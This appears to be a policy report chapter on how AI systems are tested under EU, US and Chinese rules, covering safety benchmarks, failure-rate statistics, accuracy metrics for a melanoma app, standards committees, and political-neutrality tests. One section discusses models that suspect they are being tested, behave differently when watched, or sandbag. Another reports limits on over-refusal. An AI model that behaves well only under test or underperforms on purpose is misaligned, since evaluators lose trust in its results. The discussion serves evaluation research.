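Even a regulator with firm views on acceptable risk would need good tests. Vanschoren (2025) reviewed the available safety benchmarks for the Joint Research Centre in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, which is in the same collection as Erben and colleagues' study of compute thresholds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring method, and a safety benchmark scores harmful behaviour instead of general ability.

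Vanschoren found safety benchmarks useful but immature. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations. Many are narrow, and many include AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Tests of cyberattack skills are fairly mature, while tests of manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. The coverage also matches the Code poorly, because researchers have worked a lot on biased or offensive text but the Code is mostly about misuse and security. The European Commission (2025) reported that its researchers had reviewed about 110 studies of the shortcomings of AI benchmarks in general.

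Vanschoren would let a model count as a systemic risk for either its general abilities or its harmful tendencies, because a model with average abilities can still be unusually willing to help with an attack. Since thorough safety testing is expensive, Vanschoren proposes a cheap first screen for all general-purpose models. Models would skip the expensive tests if they score below a minimum level of ability, show no warning signs of manipulation or loss of control, and are not meant for high-risk uses.

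Setting that minimum level is a value choice, because lowering it costs companies money and raising it leaves more dangerous models unexamined. Vanschoren would have a multidisciplinary expert group decide, and suggests updating benchmarks and thresholds every six months. The study, which used the Code's third draft, does not discuss who should appoint the group or who could overrule it.

### How many runs are enough

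A model that refuses to help with a dangerous task in all 300 test runs could still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher failure rates make that result even less likely, so evaluators can reject rates above 1% with 95% confidence.

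If a model has no failures in *n* runs, the result supports only a failure rate below about 3/*n* (the rule of three). Supporting a lower rate takes proportionally more runs. The last column of the table assumes that an expert spends 15 minutes checking each answer.

| Highest failure rate the result allows | Clean runs needed | Failures still possible per million requests | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
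| 10% | 30 | 100,000 | 7.5 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 | 75 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 750 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 | 7,500 hours |

Whoever picks the number of runs therefore picks an acceptable failure rate, even if the test plan doesn't include one. Neither Regulation 2026/1755 nor the Code sets a number. For offensive jokes, a 1% failure rate may be acceptable. For instructions to make a pathogen, 0.1% may be far too high, because an attacker can try repeatedly. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Current models often have much higher failure rates. On AI Luminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, many fail more than 10% of the time, according to Vanschoren.

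The 95% confidence level is also a choice. Evaluators who want 99% confidence need about 460 clean runs instead of 300 to support the claim that the rate is below 1%.

Requiring zero failures also produces false alarms. Suppose the limit is 1% and a model's true failure rate is 0.5%. The model has only about a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so the test would usually reject it even though it meets the limit. If the evaluators allow one failure, they need about 470 runs for the same confidence, and the model's chance of passing rises to about 32%. As with the portable instruments that measured diesel exhaust, the pass mark determines who bears the uncertainty, but here regulators can reduce that uncertainty by paying for more runs.

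All this assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Evaluators learn much less from 300 rewordings of one question than from 300 different questions. A skilled attacker also looks for the few questions that work, and a random sample may contain none of them. Evaluators therefore also use red-teaming, in which experts try to break a model's safeguards. Red-teaming finds failures that random sampling misses, but it does not produce a failure rate, so a regulator cannot use it to check whether a model's rate is below 1%. How long the experts keep trying is another choice that affects the result. Uuk wanted the regulation to require longer evaluations for riskier models, but the Commission left the length to each decision.

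### When the model suspects a test

A clean result is weaker evidence if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. Uuk noted that models may perform differently when they detect a test. For example, evaluators who can read a model's reasoning might find that in 96% of runs (an invented figure) it considers that it might be in a test.

In 288 of 300 clean runs, the model would have considered that it might be in a test. Only the other 12 would show how it behaves without that thought, and 12 clean runs support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 22%. Evaluators would need 7,500 runs in total to collect 300 without it. Even those might mislead, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and the tests that arouse no suspicion may be the easy ones.

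A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently as a result. It may also consider this during ordinary use, in which case its good behaviour in tests would carry over. A share of 96% would mean that a regulator cannot take the rule of three at face value for a test of how a model behaves, but it would not show that the model is unsafe. The problem is smaller for a test of whether a model *can* do something dangerous, since a success proves the ability even if the model suspects a test. A failure is hard to interpret, though, because the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

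Disabling the provider's logs hides the test from the company but not from the model. Access to the hosting infrastructure might help hide it from the model, if evaluators use that access to make their requests look like ordinary traffic. Access to the weights would help more with test detection, because evaluators could dampen the internal signals that accompany suspicion and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. They cannot do this through an API. BSA argued in April that controlled API access could fully achieve the AI Office's objectives, but it did not address the problem of models detecting tests.

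## How accurate a high-risk AI system must be

The AI Office evaluates general-purpose models itself, but the AI Act leaves most testing of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or reads medical scans, to the providers that sell them. Article 15 requires these systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to keep it throughout their life, but the Act does not define "appropriate".

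Since 1985 EU lawmakers have tended to write only essential requirements into product laws and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. If the standards bodies deliver late or badly, the Commission may write common specifications, which are implementing acts. Providers that follow either the standards or the common specifications are presumed to comply. A provider can also use its own method and defend it to the regulators.

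In statistics, "accuracy" means the share of answers that are right. The Commission told the standards bodies to use the word more broadly, to mean how well a system does the job its designers intended. A system's accuracy can differ greatly between the two definitions.

### Four choices inside one test

Suppose 10,000 people check their moles with an app, and 20 of them have melanoma. An app that never raises an alarm misses all 20 cases, so it is 99.8% accurate. An app that finds 18 of the cases and raises 300 false alarms makes 302 mistakes, so it is only about 97% accurate.

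The example adapts one from *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), which starts from a real skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. The paper identifies four choices in any such test: the metric, the balance between metrics, the test data and the pass mark. The table adds a third invented app, which raises fewer alarms.

| App | Cancers found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall (share of cancers found) | Precision (share of alarms that are right) |
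|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | none raised |
| Selective | 12 of 20 | 30 | 99.6% | 60% | 29% |
| Sensitive | 18 of 20 | 300 | 97.0% | 90% | 6% |

The choice of metric determines which app looks best. The silent app scores best on accuracy, the sensitive app on recall and the selective app on precision. Few patients would agree that a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad, but accuracy weights them equally, which amounts to setting *c* equal to *m* in the first section's formula.

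Increasing recall usually reduces precision, so a provider that cares about both has to balance them. The sensitive app finds six more cancers than the selective one but raises 270 more false alarms, or 45 for each extra cancer. It is the better app only for someone who thinks missing a melanoma is more than 45 times as bad as sending a healthy person to a dermatologist.

Developers often combine the two measures into a single number, the F-score, in which a setting called β determines how much recall counts. At the most common setting, β = 1, the selective app scores much higher, and it stays ahead until β exceeds about 5. Someone who reads "β = 5" in a test report is unlikely to realise that, for these two apps, it means accepting about 45 false alarms to avoid each missed cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each metric separately. They also note that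 any fixed exchange rate between the two errors assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against a health service's workload. Some people reject that assumption, but a provider that refuses to set a rate must still choose which app to sell.

The selective and sensitive apps could even be the same software. Programs like these usually calculate a score for each mole and raise an alarm if the score is above a cutoff, so a lower cutoff finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. Another popular metric, AUROC, measures how well the scores separate ill people from healthy ones across all cutoffs. It would be identical for both apps, so a hospital couldn't use it to learn which errors the provider had accepted.

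The test data can change the result just as much. If a developer tests the sensitive app on 500 people with melanoma and 500 without, the app finds 450 cancers and raises about 15 false alarms. Its precision in this test is 97%, compared with 6% among its real users.

High overall recall can also hide low recall for one group. Suppose four of the 20 people with melanoma have dark skin, and the app finds two of their cancers and all 16 of the others. Its overall recall is still 90%, but for people with dark skin it is 50%. The AI Act requires providers to document accuracy for the groups on which they intend to use a system. But with only four patients, the app's true recall for that group could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. A more precise estimate requires more patients from the group, so somebody must decide which groups are worth the expense. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that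 a dataset can include the right shares of women and of black patients and still include too few black women.

Finally, the provider needs a pass mark. If it compares the app with a doctor, it must decide whether that means an average dermatologist or the best one. The app's role also matters. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that an app that replaces a specialist's yearly check-ups should do better than the specialist, while a lower standard may be enough for one that supplements visits to a family doctor.

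Even with a fixed pass mark, regulators must decide how to handle uncertainty. If the mark is 80% recall, the sensitive app's 18 out of 20 passes on the measured figure alone. But that result is consistent with a true recall of about 68% to 99%, so the app fails if regulators want to be confident that the true figure is above 80%. An app that found 90 out of 100 would pass either way. At the rate in the example, a random sample would need about 50,000 people to include 100 with melanoma. A small company would probably recruit patients at skin clinics instead, and these patients differ from the people who will use the app.

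### A standard that probably won't contain a number

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this reliance on standards in 2021, when the AI Act was a proposal. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, they argued that private standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making, and that Parliament would be unable to veto the standards.

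The main reply is that standards are voluntary and mostly prescribe procedure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to cover how to select, measure and document metrics, but not what level of accuracy is acceptable. They argue that standards bodies usually avoid hard moral questions, and that scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates across the Act's many uses. The standard's scope supports their prediction. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is "not specific to any particular sector", so it will have to cover both melanoma detection and the screening of job applications.

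The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes a numerical accuracy threshold even less likely. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. Requiring apps to find 90% of melanomas would interpret the legal term "appropriate", but a standard that left the term uninterpreted would give providers a great deal of discretion.

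This reply weakens the objection that standards bodies will make the value choices, but only because it leaves those choices to providers. The makers of the selective and sensitive apps could both follow a procedural standard by choosing a metric, justifying it in writing and setting a pass mark that their own app meets. The selective app's maker would accept eight missed cancers in 10,000 people, and the sensitive app's maker would accept two.

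Regulators can check a provider's reasoning, and the penalties for breaking the rules are large. A medical app would normally also need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. But most providers of systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, which includes areas such as education and employment, assess their own systems. Authorities can demand these providers' technical documentation, but a rejected job applicant cannot.

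In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a compromise in which standards would require a minimum of testing and public reporting, leaving the ethical decisions to people closer to each use. A hospital that knew each app's errors per 10,000 patients could choose between the two or ask for a different cutoff. This would work best where the buyer shares the interests of the people affected. An employer that buys software to rank applicants mainly cares about finding a good candidate quickly, and loses little when the software wrongly rejects another.

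### Who sits on the committee

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. National bodies appoint the experts who write the drafts. Anyone in a member country may comment on a draft, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and the members normally hold a formal vote afterwards.

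Outsiders can't easily find out whom the experts work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the committee. The European Commission replied that it had no official figures. JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's affiliation without consent.

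The Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That is weak evidence against the complaint, because an independent consultant may have clients in the industry and doesn't have to name them. The Commission declined to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups. Those rules would exclude people who work for AI providers, and the committee needs their technical knowledge.

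Consumer, environmental, trade union and small business organisations also have representatives. The EU helps fund their work, giving the consumer group about €1.4 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 for every kind of standard they follow. The small business group leads the working group that wrote the standards on risk management and quality management.

Commission officials attend as observers without a vote, but they influence the content. They ruled out an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules because it mainly concerns risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights. This check for consistency with the law therefore determined whose interests the quality management rules would protect.

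Parliament has no vote at any stage. It can object only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard, so the Commission judges objections to its own decision to publish.

### Two rulings that brought standards into EU law

The Court of Justice has made standards less private. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder's suit against a supplier of crushed stone, the court held that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, so EU judges can interpret it. The court based this partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting closely.

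In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups wanted free access to harmonised standards, including some on toy safety, that the Commission had refused to release. The court ruled for them because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

Both rulings concern finished standards, so a patient will be able to read the accuracy standard but may never learn who argued for a weaker one. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and lists of participants are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, in a letter calling for a *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to such documents. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed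 the case on 25 November without finding maladministration.

### The missing accuracy standard

The Commission asked in 2023 for AI standards by April 2025 and later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to slides that the Council of the EU circulated. In October 2025 the standards bodies assigned a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure "exceptional and temporary". The measure kept the public comment period but removed the separate formal vote after it. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

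Standards work on accuracy has fallen behind work on the other subjects. The committee originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness in prEN 18229-2, but by July 2026 that number belonged to a standard on transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. Accuracy is now a separate project, prEN 18229-4, which began on 4 August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists no draft for it.

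The quality management standard, EN 18286, opened for public comment in late 2025 and gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At that pace, the accuracy draft would have to go out for comment by about January 2027 to be ready when the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

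The Commission could adopt common specifications as a fallback, but it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. That choice affects who has a say, because national officials vote on common specifications but guidance needs no vote.

Common specifications can also set the numerical thresholds that standards tend to avoid. Implementing Regulation 2022/1107, under the EU's law on diagnostic tests, sets such thresholds for HIV tests. A first-line laboratory test must detect every true positive sample in a panel of several hundred and give a negative result for at least 99.5% of uninfected blood donors. Officials thus accepted some false alarms but no misses in the panel. The HIV rules show that regulators can set a threshold for a single use, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are right that no single threshold could work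 for everything the AI Act covers.

### What the 2026 amending law changed

The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers attribute the delay to the late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

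The Commission originally proposed that the duties start some months after it decided that standards and other support were ready, and by these dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council made the dates fixed, so the Commission does not decide when the duties begin. If the accuracy standard is still missing in December 2027, providers will have to interpret "appropriate" without it.

The delay also affects products sold after it ends, because the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. According to the preamble, a provider that has sold one unit before that date may keep selling identical ones. A company could therefore launch its melanoma app in July 2028 and sell it for years without meeting Article 15, although medical device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.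 The exemption for existing systems spares companies from redesigning finished products, but leaves patients and job applicants with less protection for as long as those products are sold.

The law also gives the Commission a new power to limit particular AI Act duties for products, including those in Article 15, where sector laws protect people at least as well as the Act. The Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying these cases by 2 August 2027, and the limits must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

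Judging whether two laws protect people equally well can require a value choice. EU medical device law requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. A melanoma app that finds every cancer in people with light skin but only half of those in people with dark skin might pass that test, because it helps patients overall. The AI Act's rules on data and documentation put more weight on differences between groups. Whether the two laws are equivalent depends on how much unequal performance matters when the average is good. The word "overall" may allow stronger protection of health to make up for weaker protection against discrimination, though the law also requires the Commission to compare specific duties.

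Lawmakers themselves decided that an AI system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. They also moved machinery almost entirely out of the AI Act and told the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by delegated act.

Parliament or the Council can veto the delegated acts on sector laws, so Parliament will have more control over whether Article 15 applies to a melanoma app than over what the article requires of the app. If the Commission misses the August 2027 deadline, the duties for products will apply in full a year later, and a government could sue the Commission for failing to act, as Sweden did over endocrine disruptors.

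## Testing AI for political content in the United States and China

A company can check a melanoma app's accuracy against biopsies, but no comparable evidence shows whether a chatbot has answered a political question acceptably, so whoever writes the test has to decide what an acceptable answer is. The US and Chinese governments have each declared a political value that AI systems must respect and have left the method of checking compliance to lower-level documents.

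### An order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Its developer may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

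The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI. It names no right-wing ideology.

Supporters could point to a real failure, in which one company's image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order says the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work but should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda.

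Smith (2026) argues in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that the administration takes an ideological position itself when it treats efforts to reduce discrimination as ideological interference. Her example is a hospital algorithm that assigned Black patients half the care of equally sick White patients. People could disagree about whether a developer who corrects the algorithm is making it more accurate or building in a social agenda.

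### What counts as evidence of neutrality

Trump left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to write the two principles into every new contract for a language model. Agencies must also add the principles to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It is not binding for national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to those systems too.

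At a minimum, a vendor must supply its rules on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and performs, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. An agency that wants more assurance, for instance about a chatbot that the public will use, can ask for further evidence:

- the standing instructions that the developer gives the model
- the kinds of answer that its filters block
- any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator
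- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests

A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

The memo does not define a neutral answer, list the topics to test or set a pass mark. Hickok (2026) criticised it in Lawfare in March for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. But if OMB had written a list of correct answers, the government would have had official positions on contested subjects, which the next president could have rewritten. Disclosure avoids this but leaves each agency's officials to judge what vendors send them.

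The order's emphasis on intent also makes testing harder. A model can pick up a political lean from its training data without anyone intending it, and a test of its answers may reveal the lean but not the reason for it. The model's standing instructions and training records are better evidence of what the developer intended, but agencies do not have to ask for them.

### One question, several neutral answers

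Suppose an official asks a model whether states should require voters to show photo ID. In polls, about four in five Americans support such a requirement. Evidence weakens the main arguments both for and against it. Voters very rarely impersonate someone else at a polling station, and *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters* (Cantoni and Pons, 2021) found that strict ID laws had no significant effect on turnout.

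| Meaning of "neutral" | What the model should do | Who might call it biased |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both sides alike | Make an equally strong case for and against | People who think one side has better evidence |
| Follow the evidence | Report that the fraud and the effect on turnout both seem small | Campaigners on both sides |
| Reflect public opinion | Present the requirement as the mainstream view | The minority who oppose it |
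| Take no position | Describe the laws and stop | Users who wanted an assessment |

Vought's only example of a bias test is "prompt pairs" on political topics. An evaluator might ask for one essay supporting photo ID and another opposing it, then compare their quality. This tests whether the model treats both sides alike but doesn't cover the other three meanings.

The method works fairly well for photo ID but badly for questions that have a factual answer. Suppose an evaluator asks for one essay arguing that humans caused most of the recent global warming and another arguing that they didn't. A model that adds a correction only to the second essay fails the prompt-pair test, even though the truth-seeking principle requires that correction. Someone therefore has to decide whether a question is factual or ideological before testing a model on it, and the two political sides often disagree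 about that.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has called true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible", according to FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent 'woke AI'* (2025). Some tests can still be useful, because a model that writes a polished speech for one party's candidate but refuses to write one for the other's is biased by almost anyone's standard.

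### How researchers have measured political bias

Published studies compare models with different reference points, and the choice largely determines what counts as the centre.

The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, places people on an economic left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave it to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other conditions. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average. But the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly influenced the scores, so a vendor can influence its result by choosing the test conditions.

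*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compared models' votes on parliamentary motions with how the parties had actually voted, then placed models and parties on the same map. This is more concrete than a questionnaire, but the political centre still depends on the country. A model in the middle of many European parliaments would probably look left-wing in the US Congress.

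*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans on how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. This is the best evidence the order's supporters have, but it measures how answers look to readers, and an accurate answer can look slanted.

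Anthropic published a prompt-pair test in November 2025, a month before the OMB memo. It used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and measured how often a model treated both sides alike. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. One of Anthropic's own models graded the responses. Under the memo, a test like this would count as evidence, and any competitor could submit a different one.

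AI judges still need a definition of neutrality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used several language models to rate the neutrality of articles in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an AI-written rival. The researchers gave the judges a definition inspired by Wikipedia's own neutrality policy. To check whether this favoured Wikipedia, they repeated the ratings without the definition on 100 pairs of articles. The verdicts hardly changed, possibly because the judges had learned a similar idea of neutrality from their training data.

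### From "ensure" to "reasonable efforts"

In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, wrote three versions of a clause to apply the principles. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their models followed the principles, and named DEI as an example of a dogma. The government could test a model at any time with its own benchmarks and did not have to reveal them. As with the AI Office's logs, keeping the benchmarks secret protects the test but stops vendors from disputing what the questions treat as neutral.

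The June draft dropped the reference to DEI but was stricter because vendors now had to "ensure" compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the revised clause.

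The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, drops the neutrality duty. Vendors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, thought the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could label any content they disliked as ideological (FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

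The Pentagon kept the neutrality principle. Its October guidance includes model contract terms that give a vendor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). Parts of the department may adapt the terms to each purchase. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and that it might deter smaller contractors. Two buyers acting under the same presidential order thus have quite different rules on neutrality.

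### China's question banks

The Chinese rules apply to AI services for the public, not to government purchases. Regulations that government agencies issued in 2023 require these services to uphold "socialist core values". An official standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical criteria for this requirement and took effect on 1 November 2025. Although the standard is formally only recommended, authorities can use it when they register and test services that could shape public opinion, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk.

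The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, "harming the national image" and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, for example by gender, age or belief. The rest include defamation, breaches of privacy and copyright, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields like medicine.

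| Requirement | What it controls |
|---|---|
| At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content in any data source | Which sources a developer may train on |
| At least 96% acceptable in a manual check of 4,000 training items | How thoroughly the developer filters the data |
| At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | What the filters look for |
| At least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more for each core-values or discrimination risk | Which subjects the test covers |
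| At least 90% acceptable answers to 1,000 of those questions | How many bad answers a model may give |
| At least 95% refusals on 300 questions that it should refuse | How often it may answer forbidden questions |
| At most 5% refusals on 300 questions that it should answer | How evasive it may be |

The standard fixes the size and coverage of the question banks, and providers write the questions. The two limits on refusals are in an appendix of reference methods, while the 90% pass rate is in the main text.

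Without the cap on refusing acceptable questions, a cautious company would train its model to avoid politics altogether. The questions that a model should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Users therefore get answers more often, but those answers must avoid the 31 risks. For a question about the political system, this leaves little room for any account that the authorities do not accept.

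The two 5% margins can lead to very different numbers of errors. Suppose users ask a million questions, 1,000 of which the model should refuse. A model at both limits would answer 50 of those and refuse 49,950 acceptable questions. The real number of mistaken refusals would probably be lower, since everyday questions are easier than test questions, but the standard still allows many more mistaken refusals than answers to questions the model should refuse.

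The pass rate is also less strict than it looks. A provider that followed the minimum sizes could have 400 core-values questions among its 2,000, or about 200 in a sample of 1,000. A model that failed half of those and nothing else would still score 90%. Regulators would be unlikely to register such a model, so the figures are best read as a minimum. Officials' unpublished judgment when they review a service may matter more.

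Providers also have to sort questions into the two refusal banks. For example, a question about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 is about history, which a model should discuss, but an honest answer could count as harming the national image. The same problem of classifying questions before testing arises in the United States, but a Chinese company has a much stronger reason to choose refusal.

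Supporters can argue that the standard makes a vague political duty predictable. A start-up knows how many questions to prepare and what score to reach, and the same tests cover discrimination and privacy, which also concern regulators elsewhere. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the draft version mainly aimed to prevent content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. CSET also questions how far companies will comply while they rush to release new models.

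### Who can object

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the value | The president, for federal purchases | The party and state, for public services |
| Who wrote the test | Vendors, though agencies may run their own | A national standards committee wrote the method, and providers write the questions |
| What is public | The order, memo and GSA clause, but not necessarily the government's benchmarks | The standard, but not necessarily the question banks |
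| Who can contest it | Vendors, campaigners and Congress, with recourse to the courts | Companies and experts, mainly on technical details |

About 40 organisations helped draft the Chinese standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The committee published a draft for comment in May 2024 and put the final text online two months after its adoption in April 2025. Companies could influence the numbers, but someone who publicly objected to the underlying value, by arguing that a chatbot should be free to criticise one-party rule, would be challenging the party itself.

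In the United States, Congress did not vote on the neutrality principle either, but it could pass a law to change or end the policy, and a new president could revoke the order. A vendor can challenge the termination of its contract before a judge. GSA took two rounds of public comments and then removed most of the language that commenters had criticized.

An American company that rejects the order's idea of neutrality loses federal customers but can still sell the same model to everyone else, while a Chinese provider that rejects socialist core values cannot lawfully offer its service to the public. The American rule could still affect other customers if a company has only one model and adjusts it to please the government. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thinks that even the final GSA clause leaves officials some room to "force the hand of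 a vendor", though much less than the drafts did.
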